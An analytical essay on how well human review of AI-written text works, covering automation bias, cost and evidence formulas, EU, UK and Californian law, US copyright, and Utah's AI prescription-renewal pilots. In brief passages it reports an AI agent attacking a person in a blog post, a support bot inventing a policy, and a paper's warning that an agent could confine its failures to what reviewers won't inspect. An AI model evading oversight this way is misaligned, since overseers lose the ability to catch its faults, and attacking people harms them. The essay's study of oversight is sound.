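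For someone checking emails, the irony worsens as the system improves. An employee who reads 100 drafts a day will see about two faulty ones daily if the error rate is one in 50. At one in 5,000, the employee will see about one every ten working weeks and is unlikely to be expecting it.

That doesn't make the better system more dangerous overall. If the employee catches a third of the errors in the first system, about 13 in every 1,000 replies go out with an error. If the employee catches none in the second, one in every 5,000 replies does. Bainbridge's point matters most when the rare errors are severe and only a practised person could handle them. An employee who has not looked up a safety sheet for a year may no longer know where the shop keeps them.

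### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

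One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had acted on the instrument readings.

Buscaglia only partly fits the description. King Features dropped him within days, and he accepted all the blame, telling NPR that the newspapers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate and I betrayed that trust", according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. But he had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since he chose to use ChatGPT and could have looked up the titles. He had no control over King Features' lack of an editor or the decision to print the section unread.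 Bell's apology is unusual because she publicly named her own decision as one of the causes.

The employee who approves four hundred drafts an hour is a clearer case of a "liability sponge". The shop has little incentive to improve the review, because even a bad reviewer can take the blame.

### Two arguments against relying on review

All of these failures might seem fixable with more care. Two papers from 2026 argue that the trouble goes deeper.

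Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear down the abilities a reviewer needs, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its users can follow them while doing their own work. Most requests for approval are routine, which encourages quick, automatic judgement, and people don't easily switch to careful reasoning halfway through a task. The more they rely on the agent, the less they practise looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, and newcomers may never learn to do the task at all. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its users won't inspect could confine its failures to those places.

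They consider the reply that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan already under way. Following such a plan is much harder than judging one document.

The experiments on automation bias and fatigue support the first steps of this argument well, but the later steps are less certain. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of a long-term decline in thinking partly on users' own reports and on early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence falls far short of showing that these people would make worse reviewers.

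Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, object to review on logical grounds, using British policing as their example. They start with older AI tools built for one task, such as estimating the chance that someone will reoffend. Such a tool gives a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds context that the tool lacks, without having to check the calculation.

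A language model that summarises evidence or assesses a case does the officer's analytical work. To spot an error in its analysis, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out. Relins and Birks argue that the model adds nothing if officers can do this, and that otherwise verifying its output means redoing the work it was supposed to save. A police force therefore saves time only to the extent that it gives up meaningful review.

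Relins and Birks also do not think it is safe to reserve careful review for important cases, because a text's importance depends on how people later use it. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. They recommend using narrow tools wherever possible and pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers can show how the models behave there.

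### When checking is cheaper than writing

Relins and Birks are right about some texts but not all. Let W be the time a person needs to write a text unaided, V the time to check a machine's version properly, and K the time to correct it. The time saved is

W − (V + K)

Their argument is, in effect, that V is about as large as W. For the reading list, V was far smaller. Suppose a writer needs three hours to choose and describe 15 books, 15 minutes to look up the titles in a machine's list, and an hour to replace the ten false ones. Using the machine's list saves 180 − (15 + 60) = 105 minutes, even if the list is as bad as Buscaglia's.

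The advice about the pressure cooker's seal is closer to what Relins and Birks describe. To check it, an employee has to find and read the safety sheet, and writing two sentences after that takes little time. A summary of a long witness statement falls in between. An officer can compare each sentence of the summary with the statement fairly quickly, but must read the whole statement to find what the summary left out.

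The difference also affects how well people review. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. In other studies, explanations made over-reliance worse. This suggests that a drafting system should supply something the reviewer can check, such as a link to the order record or a library entry for each book, rather than a paragraph of reasons. The link has to come from the record itself, because a model can also invent references.

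### Ways to raise the catch rate

Mitchell and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up on review. They list measures that could support reviewers, several of which address the failures described above:

- The reviewer records their own decision before seeing the machine's.
- The company plants known errors among the drafts and counts how many the reviewer catches.
- Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
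- Someone who benefits from an approval does not give it.

Planted errors seem especially useful given the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Planted errors measure the catch rate, and if the company tells the reviewer about each miss, they also provide the feedback that participants needed before they stopped trusting a bad adviser. A shop could add one false draft about seals to every hundred real ones, provided the software never sends the planted ones.

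Each measure has drawbacks. Deciding before seeing the draft takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save, so it suits a yes-or-no decision about a refund better than a long reply. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on whatever is monitored. They also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

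Another approach is to give reviewers less to read. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients and checks them against the structured prescription data. If the dose or timing doesn't match, or a warning is missing, the system holds the text until a person has reviewed it. This should reduce reviewers' fatigue, but the design has not yet been tested in a user study, and errors that the check misses would reach patients without human review.

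### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Studies that compare people and AI working together with each working alone pose a harder challenge to human review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments. Wilson and colleagues cite it in their criticism of the loop metaphor. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination tended to do better than the stronger of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

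These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved a lot since. There are probably more tasks now that the AI does better alone, and where a person who overrules it may do harm. The later finding that people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice shows how that could happen.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they fix more bad drafts than they spoil good ones. Let e be the share of drafts that are faulty, r the catch rate, and s the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors if

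e × r > (1 − e) × s

If 2% of drafts are faulty and the reviewer catches a third of those, that is about 0.67% of all drafts. Review then adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer spoils more than about one in 147 good drafts. A better model produces fewer faulty drafts, so spoiling even fewer good ones is enough to make review harmful.

But the formula counts every error equally. A reviewer who sometimes replaces a correct delivery date with a wrong one, but occasionally stops dangerous advice about a seal, may add errors overall while reducing harm. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people made a decision with AI advice, and researchers scored the decision's accuracy. The experiments did not test whether somebody should have the authority to offer a free cooker, or who answers to the customer afterwards. A company could respond to the finding by letting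 reviewers stop a draft and send it to a specialist, but not rewrite it themselves.

### What weak review justifies

A reviewer who misses two-thirds of dangerous replies still stops the other third. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors therefore supports removing the reviewers only if review makes things worse or its cost exceeds the harm it prevents.

Weak review does damage when a company replaces a better check with it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 replies are faulty and an automatic check catches half, so 15 get through. If the company replaces that check with a tired employee who catches a third, 20 get through. If it keeps both, and they miss errors independently, only 10 do. The newspapers made a worse substitution, because they gave up their own checks and relied on an editing process at King Features that they had never verified.

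A low catch rate is therefore a reason to improve the check or to use the system for fewer tasks. For a reading list, improving the check means giving someone 15 minutes and the specific task of looking up each title. The shop could automate only the replies about delivery dates. Relins and Birks's pause is the most restrictive option, and it is easier to defend for police evidence than for a shop's advice about hammocks.

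A rule that only requires a human reviewer can be met by any of these options or by a person who just clicks Approve. Lawmakers face the same problem when they define meaningful review. The rule would be more useful if it specified what the reviewer must check, how much time they get, and how the company will find out what they miss. If the reviewer still catches only a small share of the errors, the company knows that its reviewer is a poor safeguard, but it still doesn't know whether the replies are safe to send unread.

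## Laws that ask whether a person reviewed or wrote the text

Clicking Approve can have legal effects even if the reviewer catches no errors. In the European Union, it can in practice exempt a publisher from labelling a machine-written article, and in California it can exempt a clinic from telling a patient that a model wrote her message. Other laws give people extra rights when no human took part in a decision about them. Under American law, a text needs a human author, not just a human reviewer, to be protected by copyright.

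### Public texts in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires deployers who use AI to write or alter a text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform people about "matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a publisher must meet both conditions to be exempt.

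The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU gave extra time only to providers of systems already on the market, and only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. That grace period ended on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

People who use AI privately are exempt, but an author who regularly earns money from machine-written books is acting professionally and counts as a deployer. A company outside the EU can also be covered if it directs or authorises distribution in the EU.

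Most novels seem to fall outside the rule. The European Commission lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" among texts that need no label, presumably because they aren't meant to inform anyone. A thriller about a recent election is a less clear case, because it might convey opinions on real politics. A machine-written book on climate change, self-published in an online shop without competent review, needs a label.

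Private emails are outside the rule too. A text counts as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, and the guidelines exclude private correspondence, even when it is professional. Consumer safety is a matter of public interest, so if the kitchenware shop puts machine-written advice about worn seals on its help page, it must either have someone review the advice or label it. But it can email the same advice to a hundred customers, one at a time, without a review or a label. AI21 drew much the same line in its old hundred-person rule, which also failed to account for an error repeated across many separate emails.

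The customer may still learn that a machine wrote to her. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission limits this to genuine two-way exchanges in which the AI communicates without a human intermediary. A support bot like Cursor's "Sam" would probably qualify. If an employee approved each of Sam's drafts, the company could argue that the employee was an intermediary, so it did not have to notify the customer.

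### What counts as an editor's review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, nor is a cursory approval, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or a check by another AI system. If a model makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption.

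The summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times would have failed this test, since nobody looked up the titles. But even if a list of holiday books counts as a matter of public interest, it is unclear who would have had to label it. In the Commission's view, a company that commissions an advertisement without any say over the agency's use of AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, the newspapers might not have had to label the list, and perhaps neither would King Features, since it had banned AI. The duty would then have fallen to the freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, who could hardly have labelled the list without admitting to King Features that he had broken its ban.

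The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Companies can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance written by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate in July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month. Those that don't sign may get more requests for information from the authorities.

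The code's first draft would have required deployers who relied on the exemption to log the reviewer's identity and the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that such procedures and documentation would be difficult to put into practice and would raise particular problems for constitutionally protected freedoms.

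The final code is much less demanding. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the person or company with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and measures they use for review. They don't have to document individual reviews, so an inspector can find out who was supposed to check the articles but may find no record that anyone checked a particular one.

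The code also defines its scope loosely. Signatories must label text that has had no human review "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, that leaves out an article that nobody checked but for which a publisher accepts responsibility. The AI Act exempts an article with a responsible publisher only if it has also had review or editorial control, so a publisher that relied on the code's definition could break the law.

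### Messages to patients in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a prominent disclaimer that AI generated it, and in a chat the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters need neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions.

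None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not define those words, set a minimum review time, or require the clinic to keep a record of the review. But the reviewer must be licensed or certified, so a receptionist's approval is not enough.

Lawmakers first planned to require a notice on reviewed messages saying that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them, according to the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2024). In June, they amended the draft to exempt reviewed messages altogether, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) for its August meeting.

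The change matters because patients can check some things for themselves. A mother who knows that a model drafted the reply about her sick child might phone the clinic to confirm it. Most of the physicians in Biro's study missed the danger in such a reply. If the message had been real and the clinic in California, they could have sent it without a disclaimer because they had read it.

One argument for the exemption is that labeling every message might teach patients to ignore labels. Another is that a physician who has carefully corrected a draft may reasonably regard it as their own. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts, but a weak one, because they can instead add a standard disclaimer with almost no effort.

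The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed AB 3030 as existing law in August 2026. State licensing authorities enforce it against facilities and clinics, and the medical boards against physicians. Penalties may include up to $25,000 per violation, according to Wrigley (2024) in *California AB 3030*.

On September 30, 2026, the governor signed a stricter law, AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association had sponsored. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a clinic may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that legally requires a licensed professional. The law exempts reminders, notices of new entries in a health record and other messages that involve no professional judgement. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California bills signed in 2026 do.

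Under AB 3030 alone, a clinic could use a model to assess whether patients' symptoms were urgent and send them the results without review, as long as each message carried the disclaimer. AB 1979 probably rules this out, since assessing a patient's symptoms is normally a licensed professional's job. If so, disclosure can replace review only in messages that need no clinical judgement.

### A loan refused by email

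AB 3030 and Article 50(4) concern the text itself, while data protection law deals more with the decision behind it. For example, a woman in Germany might apply online for a €5,000 loan and receive an automatic refusal by email two minutes later.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on one of these two exceptions must still let the applicant have a person intervene, give her view and contest the refusal. This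 human review happens after the decision has been issued, and only if the applicant asks for it.

The bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal before the email goes out. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only a score and an Approve button would not meet that standard.

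In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the banks made decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with poor scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA refused to.

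After this judgment, Article 22 can still cover a refusal that a bank employee signed. A court can ask how much influence the score had, and if the employee always follows the score, that is evidence that it had a great deal.

Carefully reviewing the email does not help the bank either, because the decision is still automated if software refuses the loan and an employee then spends ten minutes improving the wording. The decision is human if a loan officer weighs the application and refuses it, even if a model writes the email and nobody reads it before it goes out. If that email gives a made-up reason for the refusal, Article 22 offers no protection, though a general duty to keep personal data accurate might.

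The Commission has proposed to loosen the general ban as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states settled their position on the package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported on the vote, and it still has to negotiate with the member states. Article 22 therefore still applies in its old form.

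### The same refusal in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

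The reform also generally lets a British bank refuse loans automatically without getting the applicant's consent or showing that automation was necessary for a contract. The tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases the bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The practical difference from the EU may be small for her, since EU banks can often rely on the contract exception and must then give her similar safeguards.

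California's regulations on automated decision-making have the most precise test of the three. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- analyse that output along with any other relevant information
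- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If nobody does all this, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain its logic on request, and normally let people opt out. It can refuse the opt-out in some cases, for example if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The state approved the regulations in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with these requirements.

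Many loan applicants will get nothing from the regulations, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank collects from a borrower. A job applicant who receives an automatic rejection is a better example of someone the regulations protect.

It is less clear whether these laws cover an automatic email that refuses a refund. California's list of significant decisions does not include ordinary refunds. In Europe, coverage depends on whether the refusal affects the customer about as seriously as a legal decision would. Refusing €60 for a pressure cooker probably doesn't, and the customer keeps any legal right she has to the money. But a small sum does not by itself put a decision outside the law. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the explanation owed to an Austrian woman who was refused a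 €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, and it treated the case as one of automated decision-making.

Under these laws, a shop could refuse thousands of small refunds automatically, and most of the customers would have no right to human review. Those customers could still sue over a false statement or a broken contract, as Jake Moffatt did over a much larger sum.

### Who owns an untouched novel

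When a machine produces articles, patient messages or loan decisions, human review alone can change the company's duties. In American copyright law, review makes no difference unless the reviewer also contributes something creative.

The leading case concerns a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register it and named his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its director, Shira Perlmutter. A federal judge ruled against him in August 2023, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed in March 2025. The appeals judges concluded from other parts of the Copyright Act that Congress must have meant human authors. The Act, for instance, measures the length of protection by the author's lifetime, lets the author's heirs inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership,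 but a machine has no lifetime or heirs and can't sign a contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office, so the judges did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI.

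In January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone do not make someone an author, given how the available systems worked. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how to express them. The same prompt can produce a different text each time. Revising the prompt repeatedly does not make the user an author either, because the office considers this closer to rolling dice again than to controlling the result. The office said its conclusion could change if later systems give users more control.

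The office also rejected the idea that a person becomes the author by adopting a text they like. In its view, picking one output from several is not a creative act. A person can hold copyright in their own writing if it remains recognisable in the output, in creative changes to the machine's text, and in a creative selection or arrangement of machine-made parts.

If a program writes an 80,000-word novel from a one-line premise and somebody uploads it unedited, then on this analysis no one owns the copyright in the text. A stranger could copy the text, change the cover and sell it in the United States, and the person who uploaded it could not stop them with a copyright claim. The premise doesn't change this, because copyright doesn't protect ideas, even very original ones.

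If the producer spends six hours reading the novel, confirms that no character resembles a living person, and changes nothing, the book is safer to publish but has no more copyright protection than before. A producer who skips the reading and writes a new final chapter owns the copyright in that chapter, even if the other twenty contain a defamatory portrait. Producers who edit heavily may get partial protection. For example, Coral Hart's proofreader rewrites some passages, and those changes could be protected if they are creative enough, but the model's untouched paragraphs would not be.

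Arranging machine-written text can give a person limited copyright protection for a book. In 2024 the Copyright Office registered *AI Machinations*, a novel that Elisa Shupe had made with ChatGPT, for the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the machine's text. The registration helps against someone who copies the whole book, but it doesn't protect individual sentences that the model wrote.

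Copyright therefore gives producers some reason to involve a writer, but hardly any to pay for a reviewer. Even the incentive to involve a writer is weak for a novel that sells ten copies, because nobody has much to gain from copying it. It also depends on applicants honestly disclosing AI-generated material that is more than trivial, as the rules require. The Copyright Office can't see how an author produced a manuscript, and nobody may challenge the author's account until the author sues somebody.

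### A signature or a careful reading

| Law | Who has to be involved | What they have to do | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | A knowledgeable reviewer or a responsible editor | Examine the substance and check the facts | The article needs no label, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider | Read and review the message | The message needs no disclaimer |
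| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data | The limits on solely automated decisions don't apply |
| UK reform | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The special safeguards don't apply |
| California's regulations | Someone who understands the output and can change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The business owes no notice or opt-out |
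| US copyright | An author | Write, rewrite or creatively arrange | The author owns that contribution |

One could object that the laws on review give companies more reason to get a reviewer's signature than to make sure the reviewer reads carefully. A company gets the same exemption whether its reviewer catches every fault or none, and only the signature is easy to show an inspector.

The objection applies most strongly to AB 3030. If a clinician's time costs $120 an hour and reading a draft takes a minute, an honest review costs $2. With a penalty of $25,000, the clinic saves money by faking the review unless the chance of a penalty is higher than one in 12,500 per message. That threshold is low enough that monitoring would deter most clinics, but a patient who receives no disclaimer has no reason to suspect that a model wrote the message, so she is unlikely to complain.

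Hospital audit logs can, however, provide evidence of fake review, because they record when a clinician opened a draft and when they sent it. An investigator could look for 170-word replies sent after three seconds. This would expose clinicians who didn't read the drafts, but not those who read them and missed the mistake. A physician who read the draft and missed the mistake has complied with AB 3030 even if the patient comes to harm.

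European publishers are in a similar position. The Commission's standard is high on paper because it requires fact-checking, but signatories need not document individual reviews, so an authority may have to infer from the published text that nobody checked it. Ten invented books in a list of fifteen would be persuasive evidence, but one wrong date would prove very little. The unions' protest also shows that requiring stricter proof has a drawback, at least for newspapers, which can claim editorial independence. Clinics and shops have no comparable claim, so lawmakers could more easily require logs from them.

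The objection is weaker against the rules on automated decisions, because under those a court can examine whether the person who signed actually reviewed the decision. How often the reviewer overrules the machine is useful evidence. Suppose 2% of a bank's automatic refusals are wrong, and an employee approves 1,000 in a row. An employee who caught even a third of the wrong ones would reverse about seven, and the chance of reversing none would be about one in 800. The employee is therefore very probably not reviewing in any useful sense. But if the system is wrong only once in 10,000 refusals, even a perfect reviewer would usually approve all 1,000. The approval rate is informative only if someone knows the error rate, which is another reason to plant known errors among the real cases.

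A signature also has some value even if the review was poor, because anyone harmed by a false article knows whom to contact. Article 50(4) requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, and the Commission wants that person's or company's contact details to be easy to find. Scott Shambaugh had no such contact details when an AI agent attacked him in a blog post.

That value depends on the responsibility resting with someone who can improve the system. California's lawmakers tried to address this with AB 2575, which passed both houses in August 2026. State law already bars a company from claiming in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would also have stopped developers and deployers of clinical AI systems from arguing that they were no longer liable because a health worker failed to override the system. They could still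 have presented evidence about who else was at fault.

The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, the day he signed AB 1979. A hospital or developer can therefore still make that argument in court, though a judge may reject it. If the argument succeeded, a tired clinician's approval would remove the disclaimer from the message and then shift the blame to the clinician. This would give legal support to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

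Under the April 2024 draft, a message would have carried an AI label even after review, so a clinic could not have used a signature to hide the AI's part from the patient. The clinic would have had little to gain from a sham review, and the patient could have decided for herself whether to ask again. Lawmakers who want both disclosure and review can require both, and mentioning the reviewer on the label would add no burden.

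## How much evidence is needed before review can stop

Laws and usage policies require human review of some texts, but a company can decide for itself whether to review most email and nearly all fiction. If an employee has read every draft for months and found few errors, whether the company can stop the review depends on how much it costs, what it prevents, and how strongly the record so far suggests that future errors will be rare.

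### What one review is worth

Let p be the chance that a draft is faulty, c the catch rate, L the average loss if a faulty draft goes out, and k the cost of reviewing one draft. Review prevents an average loss of p × c × L per draft, so it pays for itself if

p × c × L > k

Suppose 2% of the kitchenware shop's drafts are faulty, each review costs $1, and the employee catches a third of the faults, as the physicians did with planted errors in replies to patients. Review then saves about $0.33 per draft if a fault costs $50, roughly the value of an afternoon spent waiting for a parcel, and about $33 per draft if a fault costs $5,000. Review is worth its cost when a fault costs more than $150.

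When stakes are high, improving the review is also better than dropping it, by the formula. If the employee could catch two thirds of the faults by spending twice as long, each review would cost $2 and save about $67.

The cost k of review should include delays to customers as well as wages. For example, a customer may have to wait until Monday for someone to approve a delivery date.

### Where averages mislead

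A fault that affects one draft in 100 and costs $5,000 has the same expected cost, $50 per draft, as a fault that affects one in 10,000 and costs $500,000. The shop can pay for the first kind out of its income and learn from each case, but the second may involve a permanent injury that money can't undo. For such losses, a company should decide the highest probability it will accept before it compares costs.

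The size of L also depends on whose losses the company counts. If the producer of an unread novel counts only its own expected bills, the formula will understate how much review is needed, because a person the book defames may never sue.

When errors repeat, review is worth more than the formula shows, because one catch can prevent many losses. Cursor's bot, for example, gave the same invented rule to several customers. If each catch prevents m faulty replies on average, review is worth its cost when p × c × L × m exceeds k. In the $50 example, m only has to exceed three. The extra benefit shrinks once the shop has added the missing safety sheet to its records, so it makes sense to review most heavily when a system is new or has just changed.

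### What a clean record proves

The shop doesn't know the fault rate p and has to estimate it from checked drafts. Suppose a perfect reviewer checks n drafts and finds no faults. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The fault rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is 3% after a hundred clean drafts and 0.3% after a thousand.

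Reviewers miss some faults. If they catch only a share c of them, a run of n clean drafts shows only that p × c is below 3/n, so the upper limit on the fault rate p rises to 3/(n × c). If reviewers catch one third of the faults, the shop needs three times as many clean drafts to establish the same limit.

Together, the two formulas give the amount of evidence the shop needs. Review stops paying when p falls below k/(c × L). To be 95% confident of that after a clean run, the shop needs

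n ≥ 3L/k

The reviewer's catch rate doesn't change how many clean drafts are needed, because a poor reviewer leaves more doubt about the fault rate but would also prevent less harm. At $1 per review, the shop needs 150 clean drafts if a fault costs $50 and 15,000 if a fault costs $5,000.

A system can pass this test without being safe, because the test only measures whether the present reviewer is worth the money. With a catch rate of one third, the unread replies could still lose the shop up to $3 each on average. If that is too much, the shop should find a better way to check the replies or stop automating them.

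The rule of three also assumes that future mail resembles the checked mail. If 2% of customers ask about worn seals, 250 checked replies include only about five on that subject. Even if all five are clean, the fault rate for that subject could be as high as 45%, calculated exactly because the rule of three is too rough for so few replies. A shop that wants to automate advice about seals has to count those replies separately. It must also restart the count when it switches to a new model, even a better one, because the old count applies only to the old model.

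Counting failures is an impractical way to verify that they are very rare. One practitioner whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed designs driver-assistance systems and aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, proving that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years in one car. Bosch and colleagues distinguish trust based on statistics from trust based on engineering or containment, and a target this low requires more than statistics.

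### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing in practice when review can stop. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for one company. Under an agreement from October 2025, the startup Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. A patient photographs the bottle or label. The system compares the photo with Surescripts, a record of dispensed prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

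The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

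In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The original agreement did not include that threshold, but the present rule is close to it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state changed the threshold from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each medication group, and a group still needs the office's approval to move to the next stage.

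The change is a large improvement. Under the old rule, 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per medicine, and doctors might have reviewed very few prescriptions for blood thinners before the system began renewing them on its own. The approved medicines are listed in nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, doctors will now review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

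With 250 clean renewals, the fault rate in a group would be below 1.2%. If the doctors caught only a third of the faults, the limit would be 3.6%. Nobody has measured what share of faults doctors catch in renewals, which may be easier to check than replies about symptoms.

At $120 an hour, a two-minute review costs $4, which is also what Doctronic charged for a renewal at launch. Under the cost formula, 250 renewals with no faults would justify ending the review if a faulty renewal cost less than about $333 on average. That seems likely for an allergy tablet, but for a blood thinner, one serious bleed among a hundred faulty renewals could push the average well above $333.

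The second phase would supply much stronger evidence, since 1,000 clean reviews put the limit at 0.3% if the reviewer misses nothing. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of only 10% of cases. If so, 1,000 renewals would yield about 100 reviews and a limit of 3%.

Two other Utah programmes use different numbers. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the targets are for doctors to agree with the system in over 98% of the first 250 requests and over 99% of the next 1,000. The first target allows up to four disagreements. If all four were real faults, the true fault rate could be nearly 4%.

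Nolla Health's system prescribes creams and gels for acne without a doctor choosing them first. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A hundred error-free cases are weaker evidence than 250, but a bad choice of acne cream mostly causes redness or dryness. Asking for less evidence when L is small fits the formula, and the state office says it demands more when harm is greater or harder to undo.

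### The first results from Doctronic

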